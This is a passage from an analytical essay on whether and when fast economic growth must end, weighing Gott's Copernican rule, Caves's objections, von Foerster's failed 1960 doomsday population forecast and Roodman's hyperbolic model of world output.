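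An "end" here means that growth leaves its present pace, whether by rising to 30% a year or by falling to zero.

### Equal chances for every century

The simplest assumption is that growth is equally likely to end in each of the 82 centuries that remain. The chance that it ends in this century is then 1 in 82, or 1.2%.

That sounds neutral, but it is a strong claim. It gives growth an even chance of lasting another 4,100 years, about twenty times as long as it has lasted so far. The answer also changes completely if we spread the chances equally over something other than centuries:

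- Suppose every final size of the economy, up to the limit, is equally likely. Output grows about sevenfold in a century at 2%, so 86% of the possible sizes fall in the very last century. The chance of an end in this one is about 2 in $10^{70}$.
- Suppose instead that each tenfold range of remaining time is equally likely, so that growth is as likely to end 10 to 100 years from now as 100 to 1,000 years from now. If it lasts at least ten more years, the chance that it ends within a hundred is 34%.

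Both of these respect the same physical limit as the 1.2% does.

### Gott's rule

Another approach estimates how long a trend will last from its age so far. In 1969 J. Richard Gott, later an astrophysicist at Princeton, looked at the Berlin Wall and told a friend that it had a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later. Caves (2000) retells the story in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, which attacks the method.

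Gott assumed he was seeing the wall at a random moment of its life, which gave him an even chance of being in the middle half of it. The wall was eight years old, so it would have 24 years left if a quarter of its life was over, and two years and eight months left if three quarters was over.

Gott published the general rule in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). The Copernican principle, which astronomers credit to Copernicus, is the idea that we do not occupy a special place in the universe. Gott reasoned that special places are by definition much rarer than ordinary ones, so an observer is probably in an ordinary one, and he applied the same reasoning to time.

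Let $T$ be the age of a trend. If we observe it at a random moment, the fraction of its life that has passed is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least $x$ more years only if its whole life is at least $T + x$, which means that the fraction already passed is at most $T/(T+x)$. So

$$P(\text{lasts at least } x \text{ more years}) = \frac{T}{T+x}$$

Fast growth is about 200 years old, so its chance of lasting another 100 years is 200/300, or two thirds. If we date the trend from 1950 instead, where Karnofsky's first chart begins, it is 76 years old and the chance falls to 76/176, or 43%.

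The two dates belong to different trends. Growth far above anything earlier began roughly two centuries ago. The nearly straight line on the chart starts in 1950, and it could bend while growth stayed very fast by historical standards. There is also less reason to trust the second figure, because someone chose 1950 as the chart's starting point.

The physical limit makes almost no difference to either result. By Gott's rule, a 200-year-old trend has only a 2.4% chance of lasting another 8,200 years. Ruling that out raises the chance of an end within this century from 33.3% to 34.1%, so nearly all of that chance comes from how young the trend is.

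Gott also applied the rule to *Homo sapiens*, which he took to be 200,000 years old. By the rule, the chance that a species of that age ends within a century is about 1 in 2,000. On this reasoning, fast growth is several hundred times as likely to end this century as humanity is, but we can't tell whether stagnation, explosion or a collapse short of extinction would end the growth.

### Do the tests support it?

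Gott usually predicts, with 95% confidence, that a thing will last for a further 1/39 to 39 times its current age. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007) reports several tests of such predictions. On the day his 1993 paper came out, 44 plays and musicals were running on and off Broadway. By 2007, 40 had closed, all within their predicted intervals. Gott also tested the 313 heads of state and government in power that day. His predictions were right for 295 and wrong for 17, with one undecided, a success rate of 94.55% among the decided cases.

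These intervals are very wide, with the top 1,521 times the bottom. In 1993 the Conservative government in Britain had been in power for 14 years, and its interval ran from about four months to 546 years. It lost office 3.6 years later, so the case was a weak test of the upper limit.

The physicist Carlton Caves raises a more serious objection in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008). He accepts that the rule works for a collection of things picked without regard to age, because about half of them will be in the first half of their lives. But it doesn't follow that a particular member whose age we know has an even chance of lasting as long again. Gott calculates, for example, that his 95% interval would be right for 96% of everyone alive in 1993, yet the same rule gives a 60-year-old an even chance of reaching 120.

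In 1999 Caves listed the 24 dogs that belonged to members of his department and picked out the six that were over ten years old. He offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favor, that it would not live to twice its current age. If Gott's rule had been right for those dogs, Gott could have expected to win $3,000. He declined, and by 2008 all six dogs were dead. Gott replied that the rule applies to a random dog, or to all 24 together, and that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition.

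That defence does not help much with economic growth. The good results for plays and prime ministers show that the rule is reliable on average over many things of mixed ages, but we want to know about a single trend whose age we roughly know.

### What the rule assumes

Caves shows what a prediction for a single case requires. Let $S(T)$ be the probability, judged before we know its age, that a thing of this kind lasts at least $T$ years. Once we learn that it has reached age $T$, we discard all the shorter lifetimes and keep our relative judgments about the rest:

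$$P(\text{lasts at least } x \text{ more years}) = \frac{S(T+x)}{S(T)}$$

Gott's rule follows only if $S(T)$ is proportional to $1/T$, which means that half of the things that reach any age, whether ten minutes or ten thousand years, go on to reach twice that age. If instead every remaining century is equally likely to be the last, $S$ falls in a straight line to zero. If the risk is the same every year, as for a radioactive atom, $S$ falls exponentially, and the age of the trend has no bearing on how much longer it will last.

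| Assumption | Chance that present growth ends within 100 years |
|---|---|
| Each of 82 centuries equally likely | 1.2% |
| Constant risk of 0.1% a year | 9.5% |
| Gott's rule, trend 200 years old | 33% |
| Gott's rule, trend dated from 1950 | 57% |

The 0.1% risk in the second row is only an example. It is as consistent with the physics as the other rows are, because it would leave growth almost no chance of reaching the atoms limit.

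Gott and Caves disagree about how to justify the $1/T$ shape. Gott starts from Harold Jeffreys's standard prior for an unknown positive number, which makes the probability density of a lifetime $T$ proportional to $1/T$. The longer a thing lasts, the less likely we are to see it at exactly its present age. This adds a second factor of $1/T$, which produces the rule. Caves objects that long-lived things are also more likely to be around when we look, which cancels the second factor. Gott answers that someone with no idea of the scale would hold the same $1/T$ prior even after allowing for that.

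The dispute has little practical effect, because both men recommend the rule to people who cannot identify any relevant time scale. The philosopher Elliott Sober goes further than either and thinks that people without data should collect some before they predict anything. Monton and Kierland, in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, find that too strict. They imagine a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and finds two, with signs showing that one has been erupting for ten minutes and the other for ten years. It would be odd not to expect the second to continue for longer, so present age is evidence of future duration even if the exact formula is wrong.

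### When causes should override it

Gott has always said that better information gives better forecasts than his rule. His best illustration is Bill Clinton, who had been president for 127 days when the 1993 paper appeared. Under the rule, there was a 95% chance that he would remain in office for between 3 and 4,953 more days. Data on how long earlier presidents had served narrowed this to between 72 and 4,295 days. Election dates, the two-term limit and past rates of death, resignation and impeachment narrowed it further, to between 226 and 2,796. Clinton left office 2,795 days after the paper appeared, so all three intervals were right, but only the last would have been much use for planning for his departure.

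What we know about a case can also show that Gott's rule is badly off. The Chicago Cubs won baseball's World Series in 1908 and not again until 2016. Caves pointed out that in 2008 Gott's rule gave them an even chance of going another 99 years without a title. If each of the 30 clubs had the same chance every year, the probability would be 3.5%. Players' careers last a decade or two and owners change, so a team's quality a century ago is very weak evidence of its quality now.

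The rule also fails when something about the event determines when we observe it. Gott himself would not use it at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests have come to see the marriage begin.

Economic growth looks more like the Clinton case than the geysers. We know a fair amount about what drives it, and the drivers have their own time scales. Research careers last about forty years, and birth rates can halve within a generation. Under the ideas equation, growth could fade over decades if the number of researchers stopped rising, or speed up if machines took over their work. If someone can estimate these mechanisms well enough, a forecast built on them should replace the one-third. Until then, the one-third is a useful check on people who are nearly certain that growth will stay as it is, because they need a reason to expect a 200-year-old pattern to be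 so durable.

### One of the 80 fastest centuries

Karnofsky's claim that this will probably be one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries of all time looks like evidence about timing, because it places us in a rare period. The atoms limit allows at most about 82 later centuries to grow as fast as this one, unless output shrinks in between. A century in which output fell by 86% would allow one more century of such growth.

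The claim also assumes that growth continues at its present pace through this century. If growth averaged only 1% over the whole century, more than 160 later centuries could match that rate before growth reached the limit.

How rare that makes this century depends on how many centuries there will be, which the argument doesn't establish. Eighty-two centuries are less than 1% of civilisation's future if it lasts another million years, but could be most of it if it lasts another 10,000. A commenter on a copy of Karnofsky's essay noted that the last few centuries have to be abnormal "unless you posit something very cyclical".

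Even if this period of fast growth is rare, it may be far from over. A student in the first week of a three-year degree is in an unusual part of life that will certainly end, but not this month. If the fast period lasts 84 centuries, we are in the second. We can infer that the present pace is a poor guide to the very long run, so an estimate of average growth over the next 100,000 years should be far below 2%. The ranking is almost no help in estimating growth over the next thirty years.

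Finding ourselves in a rare period is also less surprising than a count of centuries suggests, because so many people live in it. Standard population estimates imply that people have lived about as many total years since 1950 as in the ten thousand years before the year 1.

### Does the list of outcomes rule anything out?

One reader complained that the essay amounted to predicting that the economy would grow a lot, shrink a lot, stay about the same size or do something else. That covers almost every possibility, so the reader did not see how the essay could change anyone's mind.

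The one thing the list leaves out is growth at today's rate for ever. But this is impossible only in the very long run, so steady growth could still continue through this century.

The best reply is that a list of possibilities becomes a forecast only when someone assigns them probabilities, and the argument shifts probability away from steady growth. The size of the shift depends on what a person believed before. Suppose someone gave a 50% chance to growth lasting forever and 2% to its ending this century. If they accept the limit, they have to spread that 50% over the dates when growth could end. Spreading it in proportion to the probabilities they already gave those dates doubles each one, so the chance of an end this century rises to 4%. For someone who gave 90% to endless growth and 2% to an end this century, it rises to 20%.

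Few people who think about it believe in endless growth. The argument will bother people who extend the trend without thinking about where it leads. But an economist who expects 2% growth a year until 2100, and has no opinion about the year 10,000, has not assigned any probability to endless growth, so ruling it out gives them no reason to change the forecast.

### A limit that was close

Some arguments from limits do produce dates. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price made one in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). Science had grown by about five orders of magnitude in under three centuries, or roughly tenfold every fifty years, which means doubling every fifteen. Price pointed out that it could not grow by another two orders of magnitude, because there would then be "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog in the population". He put "scientific doomsday" less than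 a century away. Today in Science History reproduces the passage in *Science Quotes by Derek J. de Solla Price*.

He was less certain that the slowdown had already begun. "Perhaps now a post adolescent quiescence has set in," he wrote, as quoted in The Scientist's *Science's Go-Go Growth*.

Price's limit was only a few doublings away. A review of the book in The New York Review of Books put trained scientific workers at about 2% of the labour force. Going from 2% to 100% takes 5.6 doublings, or 85 years at Price's rate, if the labour force stays the same size. Nobody expects every worker to become a scientist, so growth had to slow sooner. If science could never employ more than one worker in ten, about 35 years were left, and if the ceiling was one in five, about 50. We don't need to know the ceiling precisely to conclude that growth in the number of scientists would slow within decades.

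Price was broadly right about the number of scientists, at least for countries that already had many. In the United States, the number of new physics doctorates per year rose exponentially for about a century, then stopped rising around 1970. Twenty-five years later it was still about 1,000, when the old trend would have given about 10,000. A number that doubles every fifteen years grows 16-fold in sixty years. If the number of scientists had grown that fast in a country where they began as 2% of workers, and the workforce had doubled over the same period, about 16% of workers would now be scientists, which is far more than in any country today.

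Scientific publishing did not slow in the same way. In an article excerpted by Digital Scholarship, Caroline Wagner and Dae Joong Kim conclude that the number of publications still appears to be growing exponentially, contrary to Price's prediction. In *Big Science*, Wang and Barabási (2021) write that the scientific literature doubles every 12 years, that science has grown virtually without interruption, and that 80 to 90% of all the scientists who have ever lived are alive now.

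That last figure is not a fresh count. Price gave the same range on the first page of his book in 1963, and people have been repeating it ever since. A new count that high would be strong evidence against him. With a doubling time of 15 years, 87.5% of all scientists would have started work within the past 45 years, so such a high share would suggest that numbers have kept growing at nearly the old rate. The evidence on publications is better, but it does not contradict the limit he calculated. The number of papers can keep rising after the number of scientists in rich countries levels off, because each scientist can put their name to more papers and other countries can build up their own research. Price's argument dated the slowdown in the number of scientists, and it was a mistake to apply that date to everything connected with it, such as the number of papers.

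### Counting the doublings left

Price could give a date because so few doublings remained.

| Limit | Doublings left | Doubling time | Latest date for an end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every worker a scientist (from 1963) | 5.6 | 15 years | 85 years |
| Energy use equal to all sunlight reaching Earth | about 13 | 30 years | about 400 years |
| One of today's world economies per atom | about 230 | 35 years | about 8,200 years |

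A nearby limit also slows growth before we reach it. On a logistic curve, when a quantity is at one-ninth of its ceiling, it still grows at 89% of its original rate. Three doubling times later, it is at half its ceiling and grows at half its original rate. Most of the visible slowing happens within the last few doublings, which for science in 1963 meant the next few decades. The atoms limit is so far off that it would have no measurable effect on growth this century or for about seventy centuries after it.

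A limits argument gives a useful date only when few doublings remain and the limit stays where it is. Malthus's limit moved, while Price's held better because no invention can make scientists outnumber workers.

To turn Karnofsky's argument into a forecast for this century, someone would have to find an input to growth that can double only a few more times and that nothing else can replace. Human researchers may be such an input, but only if machines cannot do their work.

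## Why did the 1960 forecast of infinite population by November 2026 fail?

Hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date, so it has to end even without an outside limit. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, calculated such a date for the human population in *Doomsday* (1960), published in *Science* that November. They fitted a curve to two thousand years of population estimates, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. World population in 2026 is about 8.3 billion and grows by less than 1% a year. The forecast is still instructive because it looked good for more than thirty years and relied on much the same feedback loop as the arguments for an economic explosion.

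### A growth law for creatures that cooperate

Earlier forecasters had usually assumed that population had an upper limit. *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* recounts how the biologist Raymond Pearl and others repeatedly predicted a maximum human population, and how the population passed each one.

Von Foerster and his colleagues accepted that ceilings apply to fruit flies in milk bottles, where more flies compete for the same food. But humans communicate, so they can form coalitions. If the coalition is strong enough, the whole population resembles a single player in a game against nature, and extra people make that player stronger. The growth rate should then rise with population $N$:

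$$\frac{1}{N}\frac{dN}{dt} = a_0N^{1/k}, \qquad N(t) = \frac{K}{(t_0 - t)^k}$$

This is the hyperbolic law with exponent $b = 1/k$, and $t_0$ is the date at which population becomes infinite. To find the constants, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, after discarding any that looked like copies of others. The best fit was:

- $t_0 = 2026.87 \pm 5.50$ years
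- $K = (1.79 \pm 0.14) \times 10^{11}$
- $k = 0.990 \pm 0.009$

The typical error was about 7%. Because $k$ is so close to 1, the yearly growth rate is roughly 1 divided by the number of years left, so it is 1% with a century to go and 10% with a decade to go. Each doubling takes about half of the remaining time. (The paper prints a factor of 0.445, but its own equation gives 0.503.)

The decimal in 2026.87 corresponds to about 13 November, which was also von Foerster's birthday. The error margin was eleven years wide, so the exact day was not meaningful.

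### How seriously did they mean it?

The paper's subtitle predicts infinite population only *if* growth continues as it has for two millennia, which makes it a projection by the definition used here. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population and was using the equation to draw attention to a warning.

One of the paper's many jokes is to run the formula backwards to find "Adam", the moment when $N$ was 1. The result is 200 billion years ago, about eight times the age of the universe as astronomers then estimated it. The paper says the law loses its meaning that far back, since the law assumes people who can communicate, but does not consider whether it might also break down in the future.

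The paper also argues in earnest that technology had kept pace with population for a hundred generations and would do so for at least three more. Its best-known line follows from this claim. Our great-great-grandchildren will not starve, it says, but "will be squeezed to death." The claim has held up well so far, because food production has kept up with a population that has nearly tripled since 1960. Von Foerster and his colleagues were also in earnest when they recommended a control mechanism, which they called a "peoplo-stat", to hold population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level.

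The paper claimed that, with the same formula and the evidence of his time, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. By 1960 the curve had to extend only 4% beyond the last observation, so the paper put the uncertainty at about ten years.

That 4% is a share of calendar time, but extrapolation along a curve like this should be measured in doublings. According to the formula, population doubled about five times between the year 1 and 1958, and then had to double infinitely many times in the remaining 68 years.

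*Science* printed a first batch of replies in March 1961. Together with the authors' answer, *Doomsday* (Robertson, Bond and colleagues, 1961) runs to eleven pages, more than twice the length of the original paper. Critics objected, among other things, that the model ignored practical limits on how fast people can multiply, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026). The two sides disagreed about method. Demographers worked from birth and death rates, while von Foerster and his colleagues treated humanity as one system whose ability to communicate enlarged its resources.

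The exchange continued into April 1962, when the three authors replied again in "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby lists the exchange in *Papers on World Population*. The distinction between projections and forecasts mattered to both sides. Demographers at official agencies usually call their numbers projections, which makes users responsible for treating them as forecasts. The doomsday paper's subtitle gives it the same protection, but its claim to predict the date within about ten years goes further than a projection can.

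### The score

The table compares the formula's mid-year values, in billions, with rounded United Nations estimates, which change slightly with each revision.

| Year | Formula | Recorded | Recorded against formula | Growth rate in the formula | Recorded growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.62 | 4.07 | 12% above | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1987 | 4.72 | 5.06 | 7% above | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 7.01 | 6.17 | 12% below | 3.8% | 1.3% |
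| 2025 | 131 | 8.23 | 94% below | 72% | 0.8% |

For a long time the forecast seemed too low. Population was well above the curve in July 1975, when James Serrin asked "Is Doomsday on Target?" in *Science*. It was still above it in 1987, when the journal published Umpleby's "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to IBTimes UK, the equation was more accurate than many demographers' projections during the 1970s and 1980s.

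World population fell behind the forecast about halfway between 1960 and 2026. Willms (2010), in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, reports that population was still ahead in 1994, while IBTimes UK reports that it fell behind from about 1993. With the published constants, the gap in those years is around 1%, so small revisions to the population estimates can decide which is right. The shortfall was clear by 2005, when the formula gave 8.6 billion people and Dahl (2005), in *Population Equation*, put the actual number at about 6.5 billion.

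The forecast fails even at the late end of its error margin. If we move $t_0$ to 2032 and keep the other constants, the formula gives 5.8 billion people for 2000, which is fairly close to the actual population, but 27 billion for 2025, which is more than three times the actual number.

Comparing growth rates would have exposed the problem much earlier than comparing totals. Around 1960 population was growing faster than the formula required, so it rose above the forecast. By the mid-1970s the formula's rate had caught up, and the gap began to shrink. Population was still above the forecast in 1987, but it was growing at 1.8% a year when the formula required 2.5%. The total alone would have made the forecast look successful for nearly twenty years after growth had dropped below the required rate.

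The early successes were also weak evidence for the hyperbola, because an exponential fitted the data at least as well for the first 27 years. Population grew by about 1.9% a year during the 1950s. Extending that rate from 1960 would have given 4.0 billion people in 1975 and 5.0 billion in 1987, both closer to the actual population than the formula's forecasts. The same extrapolation would have been about 4% too high in 2000 and 25% too high in 2025.

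### What broke the curve

World population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the mid-1960s, a few years after the paper appeared. The cause was the demographic transition. Death rates fell first, as medicine, sanitation and food supplies improved, while birth rates stayed high, so population growth accelerated. Growth then slowed as families began to have fewer children.

The 1960 forecast did not account for why the population was growing. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), a press article, explains that the population grew because more children were surviving, not because parents were choosing to have more. Falling death rates can't accelerate growth for long, because a death rate cannot fall below zero.

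According to the paper, halving the birth rate would have stopped population growth, so births must have been about twice deaths. With growth of about 2% a year, births were roughly 4% of the population each year and deaths roughly 2%. Even if nobody had ever died again, growth could not have exceeded 4% while the birth rate stayed the same. The formula requires faster growth than that from 2002 onwards, so to stay on the curve, people would have needed ever larger families as well as ever longer lives.

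A stricter limit is how fast people can reproduce. About a quarter of all people are women of childbearing age. If every one of them had a baby every year and nobody died, population would grow by about 25% a year. The formula's predicted growth rate passes that at the end of 2022.

These limits meant that the curve had to fail before 2026, but population departed from it before reaching them, because birth rates fell. *Modeling the Pre-Industrial Roots of Modern Super-Exponential Population Growth* observes that political violence, poverty, poor nutrition and infectious disease do not seem to have slowed global growth, and that only the spreading decline in fertility has begun to do so. So humanity did not run into the kind of ceiling Pearl had expected. Canal 26's *Heinz von Foerster, científico austríaco* (2026) mentions urban life, better access to education and social change as reasons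 for smaller families, and Origo adds contraception.

The argument from cooperation was that more people find better ways to feed and protect one another, and that a better life makes population grow faster. The first claim may well be true. The second had roughly held for most of history, and the paper treated the growth rate as a rough measure of living standards. DeLong used the same relationship to estimate ancient incomes from population growth, and he took it from data that ended with the Second World War. In the decades after the war, the relationship reversed in one country after another as richer people had fewer children.

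Two thousand years of data could not have shown that the relationship would break down, since it had held for almost all of that time. The good fit showed that the mechanism had worked in the past, but the forecast depended on it continuing to work once parents could expect their children to survive and could choose how many to have. In 1960 there was already evidence on this from countries such as France and Britain, where birth rates had fallen long before, but it was not visible in world totals because most people lived elsewhere.

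The world's birth rate has since fallen roughly as the paper asked. IBTimes UK puts it at slightly less than half its 1960 level. Some governments pushed hard for this, most notoriously China with its one-child policy, but birth rates also fell in many countries that had nothing like the paper's "peoplo-stat".

### Did the economy leave its curve too?

Scott Alexander's essay *1960*, on his blog Slate Star Codex, argues that the world economy stopped accelerating because population growth did. For most of history, he writes, the doubling time of output was shrinking on a path that would have reached zero early in the twenty-first century. Around 1960 it stopped shrinking. He reasons that technology depends on people, so once population stopped growing hyperbolically, output had to as well.

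Part of this is arithmetic, because population growth has fallen by more than a percentage point since the 1960s, and that directly lowers the growth of total output by the same amount.

It is harder to explain why output per person also stopped accelerating, because slower population growth is not enough. There are about 2.7 times as many people now as in 1960, so in Kremer's model technology should be improving 2.7 times as fast, but it isn't. Alexander's explanation works only if ideas are also getting harder to find, as he accepts they are, so that steady progress needs a growing number of researchers. He also notes that a rising share of people have become researchers, which would have partly offset the effect of slower population growth.

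Alexander's chart also has a weakness: its horizontal axis shows years before 2020 on a logarithmic scale, which stretches out the most recent decades. When a reader redrew it with 2050 or 2100 as the reference year, the last points moved closer together and nearly fell on a straight line. Alexander replied with a version that plots doubling time against the size of the economy, which needs no reference year and shows the same break. This answers the objection about the axis but doesn't settle whether earlier output followed one smooth path.

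Alexander also dates the break in population to 1961. Population growth did stop accelerating around then, but it remained fast enough to match the rate given by the formula's constants until the mid-1970s.

### A newer curve with a peak in 2030

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025) repeats the exercise with data up to 2023 and finds no single law. From 10,000 to 3000 BCE, population grew exponentially, doubling about every 1,900 years. Growth then sped up gradually, on a path that would have reached infinity only in 3130. Around 1700 a much steeper hyperbola began, which would reach infinity in 2030. *Global population*, another re-analysis with data up to 2023, also finds several breaks, including one around the fall of the Roman Empire. If these analyses are right, the law that von Foerster and his colleagues traced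 back to the time of Christ described only the last three centuries.

Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. His evidence is that between 1700 and 2000 carbon dioxide in the air rose almost in a straight line with population, by 17.7 parts per million for every extra billion people. In his model, fuel allows more people to live, and more people extract more fuel. After 2000 the line bends, because population growth slows while carbon dioxide keeps accumulating.

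The correlation is striking but does not establish that fuel drove population growth. Industrialisation brought better medicine and farming along with coal, and any of these could have produced a similar line. A shortage of fuel also can't explain the recent break, because annual emissions were still rising when population growth slowed.

Yakovenko offers a different reason for the end of the hyperbola. The time scale of population growth had been shrinking for centuries, and he argues that it can't become much shorter than a human life. He therefore replaces the infinite spike with a rounded peak, using a formula from quantum physics:

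$$N(t) \approx \frac{C}{\sqrt{(t_s - t)^2 + \tau^2}}$$

Here $t_s$ is 2030, $C$ is $2.63 \times 10^{11}$ and $\tau$ is 32 years. Population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.8 billion by 2062. He also predicts that annual carbon dioxide emissions will peak in 2030, but he set the date in the emissions formula to match the one for population, so this is not an independent finding.

The curve follows the total closely from 1700 to 2023, but again its growth rates don't match the recorded ones. In his full fit, growth is fastest in the late 1990s, at about 1.65% a year. Recorded growth had peaked some thirty years earlier, at more than 2%, so the time scale of growth had already been shorter than his supposed minimum. For 2025 the fit gives growth of about 0.4%, half the recorded rate. The fall in population after the curve's peak looks even less plausible. For the population to fall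 by 2.4 billion in 32 years, deaths would have to exceed births by an average of 75 million a year, whereas births now exceed deaths by about 70 million a year.

Yakovenko allows that the peak could come a decade or two late. Even then, it would come well before the peak in the UN's central projection, which Origo gives as 10.3 billion people in 2084. The UN's demographers apply assumed birth and death rates to the number of people of each age. The future birth rates they assume may be wrong, but most people who will become parents before 2045 have already been born, and a curve fitted to the world total does not use that information.

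## Does the long record of world output point to an explosion?

Von Foerster's 1960 population forecast failed once people grew richer and began to have fewer children. There was no such obvious reason for output to depart from its curve, because income per person kept rising after population growth slowed. A growth law fitted to thousands of years of world output might therefore deserve more trust than his forecast did.

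Researchers have read the record of world output as one process that keeps accelerating, as a series of separate growth modes, or as slow growth that sped up once, around the Industrial Revolution. All three readings fit the fact that modern growth is far faster than any before it, but they lead to very different expectations for this century.

### One accelerating process

In Kremer's model the growth rate of population is proportional to population itself, which corresponds to an exponent of 1. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, notes that Kremer's own estimate of the exponent, from data up to 1960, was a little higher, at 1.22. Roodman then fitted a similar law to GWP, which he considers a better guide to a society's capacity for innovation. In its simplest form, the law is

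$$g = sY^{B}$$

where $g$ is the growth rate, $Y$ is GWP and $s$ is a constant. $B$ measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. Growth is exponential if $B$ is 0 and hyperbolic if it is positive. At Roodman's estimate of 0.55, an economy ten times as large grows about three and a half times as fast.

Roodman offers this as an outside view, a forecast based on the historical record rather than the details of the present case. The usual inside view is that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less, as population levels off and poorer countries finish catching up. He does not think the outside view should replace the inside view. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people forecast better when they consult both.

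History also contains plagues, wars and lucky inventions. If growth depends on size, each of these shocks alters all the growth that comes after it. Kremer's statistical method ignored this, because it added a separate random error to each interval between observations. Roodman wrote an equation for each instant instead:

$$dY = (sY^{1+B} + \delta Y)\,dt + \sigma Y^{1+B/2}\,dW$$

The term with $s$ is the growth that comes from reinvesting output, and the term with $\delta$ accounts for productive capacity wearing out. The last term adds random shocks, whose size depends on $\sigma$. Roodman chose this form for the shocks because it makes the equation solvable, and he warns that it may misstate how random history was.

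He tested the method on artificial histories he generated from this equation. His estimates of $B$ had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for Kremer's method. So his method is more precise if the equation is right, but the test can't show whether it is.

When Roodman ran the fitted model forward from 10,000 BCE, the date of the explosion varied widely. One of the twenty simulated histories he plotted exploded by 3000 BCE, and others had not done so by 5000 CE. The median date was 1527. When he started the model from actual output in 2019, the median date for infinite GWP was 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. In the model, the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in $10^{69}$.

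Both numbers depend on the equation being correct. The 16 years measure how precisely the data determine the median date if it is. Someone who sees even a 1% chance that the equation is wrong in a way that prevents an explosion should put the chance of no explosion at about 1% and disregard the $10^{69}$ figure.

The results also depend on the choice of data. Roodman prefers to start in 10,000 BCE and to use one observation per decade after 1950, so that short-term booms and slumps don't distort the fit. Using annual data instead lowers $B$ to 0.43. If he extends the series back a million years, the median date becomes 2041 with one observation per decade and 2060 with annual data.

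With the longer series, the model also implies that the takeoff of the human economy was very unlikely. Starting from a million years ago, it gives a 97.8% chance that the economy never takes off, and the economy took off in only one of 99 simulated histories. Roodman offers two explanations. Our ancestors may have been very lucky, and only the descendants of lucky ancestors exist to study the question. Or the model may be substantially incomplete, which Roodman says it "surely" is.

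### The time left at a given growth rate

We can check the date of 2047 by hand if we leave out the shocks and the small term for wear. Since $g$ is proportional to $Y^B$, whenever output rises by 1%, the growth rate rises by $B$ per cent of itself. Output rises at the rate $g$, so

$$\frac{dg}{dt} = Bg^2, \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\left(\frac{1}{g}\right) = -B$$

The quantity $1/g$ falls by $B$ every year, and growth becomes infinite when it reaches zero. Starting from a growth rate of $g_0$, that takes

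$$t = \frac{1}{Bg_0}$$

years. At 3% growth and a $B$ of 0.55, the answer is about 61 years, so an economy growing at 3% in 2019 would reach infinity in about 2080. To get there by 2047, only 28 years later, it would have needed to grow by about 6.5% in 2019.

The world economy was growing at roughly half that rate. The rates differ because Roodman's equation calculates growth from the level of output, using constants he fitted to 12,000 years of data. The last few growth rates hardly affect those constants. A smooth curve that passes through the 2019 figure and explodes in 2047 requires average growth of about 5% a year between 2000 and 2019, but actual growth averaged 3.7%.

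### Roodman's own checks

Recorded GWP stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 histories simulated with the model. This close fit is weaker evidence for the model than it first appears, because Roodman fitted the constants to that same record, and the simulations spread out so widely that a path can stay near the middle without matching the timing of any particular acceleration.

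Roodman therefore ran a harder test, in which he fitted the model only to the data before a given date, simulated growth up to that date, and checked where the actual figure fell among the results. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the fits for those years included earlier fast growth. The last four figures, all since 1990, were low relative to the simulations.

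If the model were right, Roodman's fourteen results would be scattered evenly between 0 and 100%. Three in a row above the 90th percentile would occur only about 1% of the time. He concludes that growth in the nineteenth century broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than his model implies.

I think these checks are the most informative part of his work. An economy that stepped up to a fast growth rate and then stayed there would produce the same pattern, with readings too high during the step and too low some time after it.

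### Several inputs, and how an explosion becomes an implosion

Roodman's equation is a special case of the standard economic model of growth, so it is more than a curve fitted to data. He also studied versions with several inputs: technology, capital, population and skills. When output feeds back into all of them, steady growth almost never occurs, and the inputs either grow explosively or decline.

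Whether the simulated economy explodes or shrinks can depend on tiny differences in its starting point. In one pair of simulations, Roodman started population at 1 and the other inputs at either 0.03117 or 0.03107, a difference of 0.3%. With the higher value, the economy is nearly static for a long time and then explodes around the year 1800. With the lower value, investment never catches up with wear, and the economy shrinks.

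An explosion can happen in these models even if ideas get harder to find. Roodman assumes that when technology becomes four times better, each unit of output spent on research yields half as much new technology. The economy still explodes because it has far more output to spend on research. Roodman writes this assumption as an exponent of −0.5, and explosive growth remains possible down to −9. American data on research spending since 1930 suggest an exponent of about −3.

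This result depends on population growing along with output. In Roodman's example, people have more surviving children when output per person is higher. Technology works against this, but only weakly. Making it ten times better reduces the number of people that each unit of output adds by only about a fifth. But richer people now have fewer children, so an explosion would need some replacement for extra people, such as AI.

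Roodman also tried adding natural resources. They start out plentiful, and sunlight slowly adds to them while production uses them up. Their slow increase brings the explosion forward by a thousand years, but the explosion then drains the resources and output crashes.

He hopes this is unrealistic. The people in the model never react to shortages by, for instance, switching to cleaner energy, and he chose the constants for illustration. But the simulation shows that a model can reproduce the long acceleration without predicting infinite output. Roodman takes the infinities as a sign that the economy is unstable and could "spike or plunge", not as literal forecasts. The time inventions take to spread would be enough to keep output finite, though it could still become enormous.

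### Separate growth modes

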